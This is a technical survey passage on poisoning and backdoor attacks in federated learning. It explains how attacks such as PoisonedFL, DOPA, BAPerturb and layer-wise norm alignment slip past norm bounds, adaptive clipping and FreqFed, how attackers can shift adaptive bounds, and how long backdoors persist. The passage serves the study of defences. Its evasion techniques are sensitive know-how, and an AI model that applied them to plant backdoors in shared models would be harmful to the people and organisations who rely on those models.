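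Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was malicious. The server picked 10% of clients per round and trained for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. For norm bounding, it clipped updates to the average norm of the genuine ones. If that bound had stayed constant at *M*, attackers who pushed in the same direction every round could have moved the model by an average of *M*/6 per round, or 1,000*M* over 6,000 rounds. If they had pushed in a random direction each round, the total would have been only about 13*M*.

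| Dataset | Error rate with norm bounding, no attack | Highest error rate from seven earlier attacks | Error rate under PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 15.6% | 43.7% | 86.3% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8.3% | 26.0% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 26.2% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

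Random guessing would give a 90% error rate on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. So the earlier attacks did as well as PoisonedFL on two datasets and much worse on the other three. Xie and colleagues also gave some of the earlier attacks an advantage by letting the attackers see every genuine update.

Other defences did little better against PoisonedFL. The error rate was 74–95% under Multi-Krum and 67–95% under FLTrust, even though FLTrust has a clean dataset for comparison. FLAME groups updates by direction, removes outlying groups, clips the rest and adds noise. It kept the error rate to 28% on shopping records, but the rate was 72–95% on the other datasets.

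Xie and colleagues found that PoisonedFL overcame norm clipping about as well with very large updates as with short ones, because clipping shortens an update without changing its direction. Norm thresholding would have rejected the very large updates, but not updates kept within the threshold.

A server could instead limit the total distance between the final model and the initial one. When Xie and colleagues tried this on shopping records, the error rate fell but remained high. Rescaling the total change shortens it but doesn't remove the attacker's direction.

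Checking clients' updates for unusually consistent signs detected the fake clients in the original attack. However, an adapted version that occasionally varied its signs escaped detection and still reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to chance.

A later test produced much weaker results. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, ran PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% malicious clients and 255 rounds. The attack reduced accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points under Multi-Krum, 5.6 under Clipped-Clustering and 8.9 under FLAME, but by 38 under the median and 51 under trimmed mean. Shorter training may explain part of the difference, since the attack ran for about a fortieth as many rounds as in Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. The two tests also used different models and divided the data differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

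Short training is not a reliable defence. In the same experiment, Mouri and colleagues tested their own attack, in which each malicious client computes an honest update and then submits a change that works against it. The client keeps the change to a size that seems normal given the global model's history, and never communicates with other attackers. This attack reduced accuracy by 63 points under Clipped-Clustering and 68 under FLAME.

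### A backdoor from a single client

PoisonedFL needs many malicious clients. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a backdoor attacker who controls only one client in 100. The server picked ten clients per round for the 50 rounds of the attack, so it would pick the attacker about five times on average. Training started from a clean model that already worked well.

DOPA focuses on the trigger, a small patch in the corner of the image. The attacker simulates several clients that train in different ways and adjusts the patch until it works on all of their models. The malicious client then trains on images with this patch and sends its update to the server. The client does not need to know the norm bound, because the server clips any update that exceeds it.

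On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% with a clipping threshold of 1.0 and 90.64% with a threshold of 0.1. A3FL, an earlier attack that also adjusts its trigger, reached 99.24% and 23.69% at the same thresholds with one client. Neurotoxin, which relies on more malicious clients, stayed below 1% at both thresholds.

The result at a clipping threshold of 0.1 seems almost too good. With ten equally weighted clients per round, one clipped update could move the model by at most 0.01, and five such updates could move it by at most 0.05, a tenth of what the looser threshold allows. A change that small seems unlikely to create a strong backdoor from scratch.

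Qin and colleagues applied a DOPA trigger to a CIFAR-10 model that had never received a poisoned update, and the trigger worked on 50.38% of inputs. It evidently exploited a weakness that the model already had. A norm bound can't remove such a weakness, which helps explain the success rate at 0.1. That rate therefore overstates how much of the backdoor came from poisoned updates.

This explanation doesn't account for all the results. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the trigger succeeded less than 1% of the time when the server used Krum, but 90.45% of the time under norm clipping. There, the poisoned updates seem to have caused most of the trigger's success. However, all the attack experiments used one random seed, and with only about five expected selections, chance could have a considerable effect.

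### Updates inside the region a defence accepts

Attackers can apply the same strategy to defences that check more than length. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes most defences as drawing a boundary around acceptable updates. Some discard everything outside it, while others gradually reduce the weight of suspicious updates. The paper's attack, BAPerturb, looks for updates near the edge of the accepted region and changes the signs of some entries. It limits the angle between each update and the previous round's global change, so each update looks ordinary, but the model drifts over many rounds.

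In tests of the BAPerturb attack, models were trained for 2,000 rounds and the attacker was assumed to control fewer than half of the clients. On CIFAR-10, BAPerturb raised the error rate to 90% under trimmed mean and the geometric median, and to 84% under the ordinary median. Under Multi-Krum, it raised the error rate to only 46%, while two older attacks raised it to 90%. FLAME kept the error rate to 18%, and RoseAgg, which gives suspicious updates less weight, kept it to 20%. On MNIST, FLAME and RoseAgg both kept the error rate below 2%.

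Zhao and colleagues did not test plain norm clipping, and their attack mainly controls the angle of an update. Their experiment therefore supports the general argument about accepted regions but doesn't show how well a norm bound would work. FLAME's success here is also weak evidence of how it would do against other attacks, since it did badly against PoisonedFL in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

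### Attackers whom the server rarely picks

The most serious objection to these attacks is the one that Shejwalkar and colleagues raise, that real attackers control very few clients. The accumulation argument shows why the share matters. If the attacker controls a share *p* of all clients and honest clients do not push back, the average total push after *T* rounds is *pTM*. With *M* = 3, reaching a distance of 10 takes:

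| Attacker's share of clients | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 33,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,300 |
| 1% | about 330 |
| 3.3% (one in 30) | 100 |
| 16.7% (one in six, as in the PoisonedFL test) | 20 |

Corrections by honest clients make the difference even larger. If they undo 1% of the damage per round, an attacker with a 0.01% share can never move the model further than about 0.03. An attacker with a 1% share can move it as far as 3, which would be enough to reach the backdoored model in the example. A norm bound should therefore work well in a large, well-guarded app unless honest clients hardly ever correct the behaviour the attacker targets.

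The number of clients the server picks per round matters much less than the attacker's share of clients. Xie and colleagues varied the fraction picked from 1% to 100% and found almost no effect on PoisonedFL. The attacker's share had a clear effect. On CIFAR-10, 5% fake clients were enough to break most of the defences, but not Multi-Krum or FLAME.

Wang and colleagues varied how often an attacker took part, from every round to one round in 100. At the lowest rate, with ten clients per round, only 0.1% of updates came from an attacker. The backdoor took longer to develop when attacks were rarer, but the researchers concluded that it would still appear if training continued long enough. They seem to have run this test without a norm bound, so it shows that rare attacks can accumulate but not how much a bound would slow them.

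An attacker can gain a large share of the clients by adding fake ones, but Xie and colleagues admit that this is much harder when the clients are verified hospitals or banks. Mouri and colleagues note that an app can also verify its clients. They suggest that an attacker could use malware instead, with each infected phone acting alone, but their experiments don't show that an attacker could infect 20% of an app's phones.

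### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

Honest training erodes many backdoors, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw in 2018, but how quickly a backdoor fades depends on the inputs it targets. Lycklama and colleagues planted backdoors in a digit model with a single boosted update and no norm bound. The backdoor on common inputs almost disappeared within a few rounds, while the one on rare inputs lasted for at least 200.

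Later attacks try to slow this erosion. *Neurotoxin* (2022) assumes an attacker who controls less than 1% of devices and can take part only a limited number of times. The attack concentrates on parameters that honest clients seldom change, so later updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor. *Chameleon* (2023) also aims for durable backdoors, on a server that clips long updates. It measures a backdoor's lifespan, which is how long the attack success rate stays above a chosen level after poisoning stops.

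*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) shows that some attacks can last much longer than others. It compared a new attack with an older one that divides a trigger among several malicious clients. On traffic signs, 120 rounds after poisoning stopped, the older attack succeeded 0.95% of the time and the new one 57.78%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were much closer, at 70.72% for the older attack and 79.52% for the new one.

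More recent backdoors last longer. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked for 100 rounds, and the attack success rate then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds on a server with no defence. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds, and its backdoor remained effective for over 1,000 more. DOPA's success rate stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under some defences, including RFA, although this may be partly because its trigger also affects clean models.

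A long-lasting backdoor also helps an attacker whom the server rarely picks. An attacker who takes part once every 100 rounds has to start again each time if the backdoor fades within ten rounds, but can build on earlier updates if it lasts for 1,000.

### Tightening the bound

Halving the norm bound *M* halves how far the attacker can move the model each round, so covering the same distance takes twice as many rounds. This works well as long as *M* stays above the norms of honest updates, because it then limits only the attacker.

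Below that level, the server starts to shorten honest updates too. Lycklama and colleagues found that bounds of 0.1 for digits and 1.0 for photographs made the model learn more slowly than necessary. Slower learning requires more rounds, which gives the attacker more opportunities. Once the server clips every update to the same length, tightening the bound further shrinks honest and malicious updates by the same factor, so the attacker's relative influence stays the same.

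## Why one norm threshold does not fit every client, layer and stage of training

A norm bound leaves honest clients' updates unchanged as long as *M* stays above the norms of those updates. Choosing *M* is difficult because these norms vary between clients and between rounds. Within a single update, norms also vary between layers, the successive stages of a neural network.

### Layers within one update

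The norm of an update depends mostly on the layers that change the most. Suppose a network has two layers, and an honest update changes them by vectors of norm 0.99 and 0.14. The norm of the whole update is √(0.99² + 0.14²) ≈ 1.00. If an attacker triples the smaller change to 0.42, the total rises only to √(0.99² + 0.42²) ≈ 1.08, so a server with a bound of 1.1 would accept the update. Even with a bound of exactly 1.00, the attacker could stay within it by reducing the larger change by about 8%.

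*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in VGG19, an image-recognition network. Some layers of an update had norms well above 0.5, while others stayed below 0.4. The ratio between poisoned and honest norms also differed from layer to layer.

Their backdoor attack keeps the norm of each layer of the poisoned update no larger than that of the same layer in the global model's previous change. The poisoned update therefore also satisfies any fixed norm bound *M*, because the average of updates with norms of at most *M* also has a norm of at most *M* (with a server learning rate of 1). Separate bounds for each layer would catch the tripled layer in the example above but not this attack, because the same argument applies to each layer.

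Yang and colleagues ran 300 rounds of training with 100 clients. In each round, the server picked ten clients, always including one attacker. The experiments covered eight defences, including Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME, but not plain norm bounding. Under every defence, the attack success rate averaged over the last ten rounds was at least 91.9% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

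They also compared limits on each layer with a single limit on the whole update. Under FLAME, the attack success rates were:

| Dataset and network | No limit | One limit for the whole update | A limit for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 7.1% | 45.8% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 7.0% | 85.3% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0.6% | 85.9% | 99.9% |

FLAME accepted the malicious client in 88–97% of rounds with either kind of limit, so the layer limits hardly affected detection. They did preserve the backdoor, because they shrink only the layers that are too long, while a single limit shrinks all layers by the same factor, including those already short enough. FLAME accepted honest clients less often than the attacker, in only 58–64% of rounds.

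Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) concentrated the poison further in *Poisoning with A Pill*. Their method confines an existing untargeted attack to a tiny subnetwork, the "pill", with one neuron or channel in each layer except the last two. The rest of the update resembles honest training, and the attacker adjusts the whole update so that its distance and angle from honest updates look normal. The table shows the error rate on FashionMNIST under Multi-Krum, with 50 clients whose data followed the same distribution. Without an attack, the error rate was about 10%.

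| Attack | 20% malicious: original | 20% malicious: with pill | 10% malicious: original | 10% malicious: with pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipping | 10.8% | 76.4% | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| Trim | 13.9% | 63.8% | 11.1% | 33.4% |
| Krum | 18.9% | 71.5% | 11.4% | 28.3% |
| Min-Max | 43.1% | 66.8% | 11.8% | 36.1% |

With a 20% share of attackers, the pill strengthened the attack in 23 of 28 combinations of attack and aggregation rule. It barely helped sign-flipping against FLTrust, and under plain averaging it made sign-flipping weaker, lowering the error rate from 94.3% to 66.7%. The results at 10% also show how much the method depends on the number of attackers. Even 10% is 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for a well-guarded app.

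An earlier attack, *Neurotoxin*, also chose where to put the poison. It targeted parameters that honest clients rarely change, mainly to make backdoors last. In a word-prediction model trained on Reddit posts, with three trigger sentences of different lengths, it extended the backdoor's lifespan from 78 to 123 rounds, from 54 to 93 and from 32 to 122. However, Yang and colleagues point out that Neurotoxin doesn't limit the size of the poisoned update, which leaves it open to detection. Their own attack and the pill do limit it.

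### Honest clients with unusual data

Suppose nine honest clients send updates of norm 1, while a tenth honest client, whose data is unusual, sends one of norm 4. With a threshold of *M* = 1.5, clipping shrinks the tenth client's update to 37.5% of its length, and thresholding discards it. Raising *M* to 4 preserves the whole update but also lets an attacker send one four times as long as a typical honest update.

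Update norms differ for ordinary reasons. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) lists the amount of data on each device, the clients' learning rate, and the model and its loss function. It concludes that no single bound suits all tasks. The fixed bounds it used for comparison ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 for recognising handwritten characters, but from 16 to 135 for one of the tasks based on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. *Adap DP-FL* (2022) also found that gradient norms varied between clients and between rounds. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) explains that a fixed threshold can therefore clip so hard that it destroys useful information, or so lightly that it has too little effect.

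Fenaux and colleagues tested norm bounding against an attacker who scales every poisoned update to exactly the bound. One malicious client was enough to defeat any bound that did not greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

Unusual data also causes problems for defences that compare updates with one another. *DoBlock*, a study by Tan, Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, examined domain skew, in which clients have the same classes but their examples look different. One of its datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Another combines four collections of digit images, including handwritten digits and house numbers. The experiments had 20 clients, and 40% of those in each domain were malicious. The attackers poisoned half of their own data and took part in the last 100 of 200 rounds.

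Most existing defences failed to stop a standard backdoor. On the digits, the attack success rate was 99.4% under plain averaging, 98.6% under Multi-Krum, 95.9% under FLAME and 99.2% under CRFL, which clips the global model and adds noise to it. The lowest rate for any existing defence was 32.1%, but that defence reduced main-task accuracy from 82% to 54%.

Multi-Krum and FLAME harmed the unusual clients, those with sketches, without stopping the attack. Main-task accuracy on sketches was 88.9% under plain averaging, but 52.6% under Multi-Krum and 41.7% under FLAME. On photographs, accuracy was above 97% under both defences. They had probably filtered out many honest updates from clients with sketches, yet the backdoor still worked on 100% of inputs containing the trigger.

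These results don't show that domain skew alone caused the failures, since some of the defences might also fail when 40% of clients are malicious and all clients have similar data. The results also depend on the attack. When the attackers divided the trigger among themselves, FLAME held the attack success rate to 7% on PACS, but the rate still reached 94.3% on the digits.

In DoBlock, Tan and colleagues' defence, each client keeps its own classifier, and the server averages only a small module that adapts images to different visual styles. DoBlock does not judge updates by their size or similarity. It kept the attack success rate below 2.5% on both datasets. However, the purpose of most federated learning is to train a shared classifier, and DoBlock's clients no longer do this.

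### Norms that shrink during training

Updates often get shorter as a model improves, because there are fewer errors left to correct. In the earlier example with 30 clients and a bound of 3, the 29 honest updates of norm 2 together moved the model by about 0.36, and one attacker could move it by 0.1. If the honest norms later fall to 0.2, the honest clients move the model by only 0.036, but the attacker can still move it by 0.1. Under the same bound, the attacker's influence has grown from less than a third of the honest clients' combined influence to almost three times as much.

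Some direct evidence shows that norms shrink during training. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) set one client's bound in each round to the median norm of its gradients, and that median fell rapidly. However, these were gradients for single examples, not complete updates. Andrew and colleagues also cite earlier work in which lowering the bound partway through training made a language model more accurate.

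Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, make a broader claim, which they call "late-stage failure". As the model converges, they argue, honest and malicious updates both shrink towards zero and become indistinguishable, which defeats defences based on distance or direction as well as length. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every client's update has a norm that approaches zero.
2. Honest updates behave like random noise with an average of zero.
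3. Attackers keep their updates about as short as honest ones.
4. Distances between malicious and honest updates are therefore similar to distances among honest updates, so Krum cannot separate them.
5. The average update is also close to noise, so the angle between it and any one update reveals little.

The first three steps are assumptions, so the paper models late-stage failure but does not prove that it happens. The first assumption is doubtful when clients have different data. For example, a model might have one parameter *w* and two clients, whose losses are (*w* − 1)²/2 and (*w* + 1)²/2. The average loss is lowest at *w* = 0, where the clients' gradients are −1 and +1. Training has converged, but both clients keep sending updates of equal length in opposite directions.

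Shrinking alone also can't defeat Krum. If all updates become ten times shorter, so do the distances between them, and Krum still ranks the clients in the same order. The angles between updates don't change either. The argument depends mainly on the third assumption, that the attacker imitates honest updates, which an attacker can do at any stage of training. A fixed norm bound doesn't shrink with the updates, so the argument applies more directly to it than to Krum.

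If the norms of malicious updates approach zero along with those of honest updates, each poisoned update moves the model less, but honest clients' corrections may also weaken.

Che and colleagues tested a small image network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which labelled dogs as cats. The attack success rate, averaged over rounds 21 to 50, was 47.1% under plain averaging, 42.0% under Multi-Krum, 37.8% under trimmed mean and 34.8% under the median. Their own defence reduced it to 18.8%. Multi-Krum had worked better in the first 20 rounds, which fits the idea that it fails later in training.

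However, the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The argument assumes that attackers deliberately match honest norms, but these attackers only mislabelled their data. As evidence that the updates became similar, Che and colleagues show two-dimensional t-SNE maps in which malicious clients are separate from honest ones in round 5 but overlap with them in round 45. Because t-SNE doesn't preserve lengths, the maps can't show that norms approached zero.

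One defence relies partly on each client's training loss, which should stay high for clients that learn from wrong labels. But clients report their own loss, so an attacker who controls a client's software could report a false value.

### Bounds that follow the clients' norms

A server can also adjust the bound during training. Andrew and colleagues designed a simple way to do this for differential privacy. The server chooses a target share γ of updates that should fall within the bound, such as one half. Each client reports a single bit, which is 1 if its norm is within the current bound and 0 otherwise. If $\bar b_t$ is the average of these bits, the next bound is

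$$M_{t+1} = M_t \, e^{-0.2(\bar b_t - \gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.5, the bound settles near the median norm. If it starts so low that every update exceeds it, it grows by about 10.5% per round, or tenfold in 23 rounds. The server needs only the total of the bits, and it adds noise to that total for privacy. On five of six tasks, clipping to the median worked as well as the best fixed bound, which Andrew and colleagues found only by trying several.

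*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* also reports faster training with an adaptive bound. With privacy noise, its model converged in 1,135 rounds using the adaptive bound and 1,218 using the unadapted version. Without privacy noise, it converged in 1,041. Neither experiment included attackers, so the results show that adaptive bounds suit honest clients but don't show that these bounds provide security.

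Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, studied adaptive clipping against untargeted attacks. They use a standard definition of robustness. Let *F* be the server's rule for combining *n* vectors, of which up to *f* are malicious. The rule is robust if, for every group *S* of *n* − *f* vectors,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

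Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average and κ is a constant. One of these groups contains only honest clients, so the result must stay close to the honest average, and the allowed distance shrinks when the honest clients' updates are more alike.

Allouah and colleagues prove that clipping to any fixed bound *M* breaks this guarantee. Suppose all honest clients send the same vector, with norm 2*M*. The right-hand side of the guarantee is then zero, so the rule must return that vector exactly. But clipping halves the vector first, so the rule returns one half as long. The proof covers bounds that are too tight, not bounds that have become too loose, and the halved vector still points in the right direction.

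Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), sorts the vectors by norm and clips the longest *k* to the norm of the next longest, where

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With ten clients and up to two attackers, *k* = 3, so the server clips the three longest vectors to the length of the fourth longest. ARC preserves the robustness guarantee, although the constant κ can be up to three times larger. The theorem applies when the server applies a robust rule such as trimmed mean after ARC, and ARC does not make plain averaging robust.

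ARC helped much more in experiments than this guarantee suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients and one attacker, and recorded the worst result across five attacks. With very uneven data, four robust rules reached 14–41% accuracy without clipping and 60–63% with ARC, compared with 70% for training without an attacker. These figures are the highest accuracies reached during training, which may exceed the final ones.

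A further theorem helps explain the improvement. It shows that with ARC, the combined vector is never longer than the longest honest one, which limits the damage if honest gradients are small when training begins. The benefit should therefore depend on a good starting point, and Allouah and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment on handwritten digits. When they multiplied the initial parameters by five, ARC no longer helped, and accuracy fell to about 10%.

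Neither the theory nor the experiments cover backdoors. In the theory, success means that the model fits the honest clients' data, and a model can do that while misclassifying inputs that honest clients rarely have.

### Moving the bound

A bound based on clients' norms also gives attackers a way to influence it. In the scheme by Andrew and colleagues, suppose attackers make up a share *p* of the clients and always report that their norms exceed the bound. The bound then rises until a share γ/(1 − *p*) of honest norms lie within it. If the attackers always report the opposite, it falls until the share is (γ − *p*)/(1 − *p*). With the median as the target, this gives:

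| Attackers' share of clients | Honest norms within the bound if attackers raise it | Honest norms within the bound if attackers lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

Attackers could still move the clipping bound even if clients had to prove that they correctly reported whether their updates exceed it. An attacker can send a very long update, which the server will clip but still count as exceeding the bound, or a very short one. Raising the bound lets every attacker send a longer update without being clipped, while lowering it makes the server clip more honest updates. The effect is small if honest norms are close together, but could be large if a few honest clients have much longer updates than the rest.

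A higher target for the share of updates within the norm bound is easier to manipulate. If the target is 90%, attackers who make up more than 10% of clients can keep the share below it at any bound, so the bound keeps rising.

One client can distort the average or the minimum even more easily than the median. If one client reports a norm of 1,000 and nine others report 1, the average rises to about 101, while the median stays at 1. One client can also pull the minimum down by sending a very small update. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) has the server shorten any accepted update above the median norm to the smallest norm in the round. The rule implies that one attacker could send an update close to zero and nearly erase every accepted update above the median, including honest ones.

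ARC limits how far attackers can raise the bound. Because *k* is at least *f*, the bound cannot exceed the longest honest norm, even if all *f* attackers send enormous updates. But attackers can lower the bound by sending very short updates. In the example with ten clients, the three longest vectors would then all be honest, and the server would clip them to the length of the fourth. Clients with unusual data are the most likely to have their updates clipped this way.

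Attackers may not need to move the bound. In the PoisonedFL test, the attack succeeded even though the server based its bound only on the genuine clients' norms, which a real server could not do without knowing which clients were genuine.

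## How FreqFed compares updates by their low frequencies

A norm bound checks only one number per update, its size, which an attacker can keep within the bound. FreqFed (Fereidooni et al., NDSS 2024) compares clients using many numbers. It expresses each client's weights as a sum of waves of different frequencies, keeps only the low-frequency waves, and accepts the largest group of clients for which these are similar.

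### The discrete cosine transform on four numbers

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) turns a list of *N* numbers, *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>N−1</sub>, into *N* coefficients. In its orthonormal form, coefficient *k* is

$$X_k = s_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\left(\frac{\pi k (2n+1)}{2N}\right), \qquad s_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \quad s_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}} \text{ for } k \ge 1$$

Each coefficient measures how strongly the list follows one cosine wave. Wave 0 is flat, so *X*<sub>0</sub> is proportional to the average of the list. Wave *k* completes *k* half-cycles from one end of the list to the other.

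The factors *s*<sub>k</sub> make the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared original numbers, so the total energy of an update is the square of its norm. A norm bound limits that total, while a frequency-based defence measures how the energy is divided between slow and fast waves.

| List | Coefficients *X*<sub>0</sub> to *X*<sub>3</sub> | Where the energy lies |
|---|---|---|
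| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 100% in *X*<sub>0</sub> |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0, 0.77, 0, 1.85 | 85% in *X*<sub>3</sub>, 15% in *X*<sub>1</sub> |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0, 1.85, 0, −0.77 | 85% in *X*<sub>1</sub>, 15% in *X*<sub>3</sub> |

Some of the alternating list's energy falls outside the highest coefficient because the fastest wave, (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), is larger in magnitude in the middle than at the ends. The last two lists contain the same four numbers, but reordering them moves most of the energy from the highest coefficient to the second lowest, because the DCT depends on which numbers are neighbours.

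For a matrix, the DCT transforms every row and then every column. Each coefficient has two indices, *i* and *j*, which give the wave's frequency down the rows and across the columns. The low-frequency coefficients are in the corner where both indices are small. JPEG compression uses this two-dimensional DCT because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a few low-frequency waves capture most of the picture.

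(The two-dimensional formula in the FreqFed paper has different scaling constants, which are not orthonormal. Taken literally, they would make most coefficients in the first row and column of a 100 × 100 matrix 50 times too small compared with the rest. This is probably a misprint, but it would change the results for anyone who copied it.)

### What the server does in each round

FreqFed runs on the server and needs no change to the clients' training. In each round, the server does the following:

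1. It applies the two-dimensional DCT to the weights that each client sends.
2. It keeps the coefficients for which *i* + *j* is at most half the side of the matrix, and lists them in a vector.
3. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of these vectors.
4. It passes the distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for groups of points packed more densely than their surroundings. HDBSCAN works out the number of groups itself and can leave outliers ungrouped.
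5. It averages the models of the clients in the largest group and ignores the others.

The rule in step 2 selects a triangle in the low-frequency corner. In a 100 × 100 matrix, the triangle contains 1,326 of the 10,000 coefficients, and its share approaches one-eighth as the matrix grows. Real networks have many layers of different shapes, and the published algorithm doesn't specify how to arrange them into one square matrix. Since the DCT depends on which numbers are neighbours, the arrangement affects which differences between clients count as low-frequency.

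FreqFed looks for poison in the low frequencies and ignores the high ones when it compares clients. It does not remove any frequencies from the model, and the server averages the complete models of the clients it accepts, including their high frequencies. Many descriptions of frequency-based defences present them as filters that remove high frequencies, where the poison is supposed to be. That does not fit FreqFed, although some other defences do delete coefficients.

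FreqFed relies on poisoning to change an update's low frequencies, so it could miss an attack that changes only the high ones. Suppose an honest client sends (1, 1, 1, 1), with DCT coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0), and an attacker sends (1.81, −0.96, 2.96, 0.19), with coefficients (2, 0, 0, 3). The cosine distance between the two lists of coefficients is 0.45, but it falls to zero if the server drops the highest-frequency coefficient. If the server kept every coefficient, the DCT would not change the distances, because the orthonormal transform preserves angles.

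FreqFed examines each round separately, and the "frequency" in its name refers to waves across the weights. Mouri and colleagues misread the name and describe FreqFed as tracking how often each client modifies individual parameters over many rounds. Testing a defence built to their description would reveal little about FreqFed.

The algorithm transforms each client's whole local model, *w*<sub>t</sub> + Δ<sub>k</sub>, although Fereidooni and colleagues often write of "updates". Because all the clients start from the same *w*<sub>t</sub>, their models are nearly parallel. Suppose *w*<sub>t</sub> has norm 100, and two honest updates of norm 1 are perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine distance between the updates is 1, but between the complete models it is only 0.0001. HDBSCAN can still separate groups at this scale because it compares densities, so multiplying every distance by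 the same factor doesn't change the clusters.

Comparing whole models also makes the distance depend on the length of the updates. If one of those two clients boosts its update tenfold, the distance between the models rises about fiftyfold, to 0.005, while the distance between the updates themselves stays at 1. FreqFed can therefore detect boosting without measuring a norm.

FreqFed accepts only the largest group of similar models, so the largest honest group must outnumber the attackers. An honest majority does not guarantee this. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and send nearly identical models, while the honest clients split into groups of 35 and 25, the server averages only malicious models. The requirement is harder to guarantee when clients have different data. FreqFed weights all accepted clients equally, so attackers gain nothing by overstating how much data they hold.

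### The evidence that weight energy lies in low frequencies

Fereidooni and colleagues concentrate on low frequencies because, they say, most of the energy in a network's weights lies there and networks learn low frequencies before high ones. They cite earlier research for both claims, but much of it concerns other kinds of frequency.

FreqFed cites two papers for the claim about energy. One is a journal article on compressing image-recognition networks. It shares its subject and most of its title with *CNNpack*, a 2016 paper at the NIPS machine-learning conference. Convolutional layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and *CNNpack* compresses these layers by clustering the filters' DCT coefficients. A conference reviewer called the technique "fairly natural" because DCTs are routinely used to compress images, but objected that weight matrices "look quite different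 from images".

The other cited paper, *Learning in the Frequency Domain* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), applied the DCT to a network's input images rather than its weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues divided each image into 192 frequency channels and found that the image classifier ResNet-50 needed only about an eighth of them to keep roughly the same accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so their result is evidence about photographs rather than weights. In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) later traced convolutional networks' sensitivity to low frequencies to natural images, which have most of their power in low to middle frequencies. That explanation gives no reason to expect the same pattern in a network that predicts words or monitors internet traffic.

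Studies of the filters themselves provide better support. *Compressing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) compressed filters by making their DCT coefficients share stored values. Compression worked best when the high-frequency coefficients had fewer values to share, which suggests that they matter less. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) measured the filters' energy more directly. In both ResNet-50 and VGG16, another image classifier, the three lowest-frequency coefficients of the nine in a 3 × 3 filter held most of the energy. An even spread would have given them a third.

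These results don't extend easily to a whole model. Neighbouring weights in a 3 × 3 filter have a reason to be similar because they act on neighbouring pixels, but this doesn't apply to neighbouring neurons or channels. *Tensor Reordering for CNN Compression* (2020) points out that a channel's position doesn't matter as long as the network sums the responses.

The measurements also concern finished weights, whereas a defence has to distinguish honest *changes* to the weights from poisoned ones. Two clients' models could have almost all their energy in low frequencies inherited from the global model, while the poison changed only the high frequencies. Energy compaction, the DCT's tendency to pack most of a signal's energy into a few coefficients, doesn't rule this out.

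### What it means for a network to learn low frequencies first

The claim about learning order has much stronger support, but it concerns the function a network computes. For a network with one input and one output, a low-frequency function is a smooth curve and a high-frequency function wiggles rapidly. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had larger amplitudes. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged the high-frequency waves more.

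Fereidooni and colleagues also cite *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), which found the same order in networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It measured frequency along the direction in which the training images vary most, so its evidence is also about how a network's output changes with its input.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) later confirmed the effect in larger networks by measuring it in modern classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) describes it as well established by experiments and theory.

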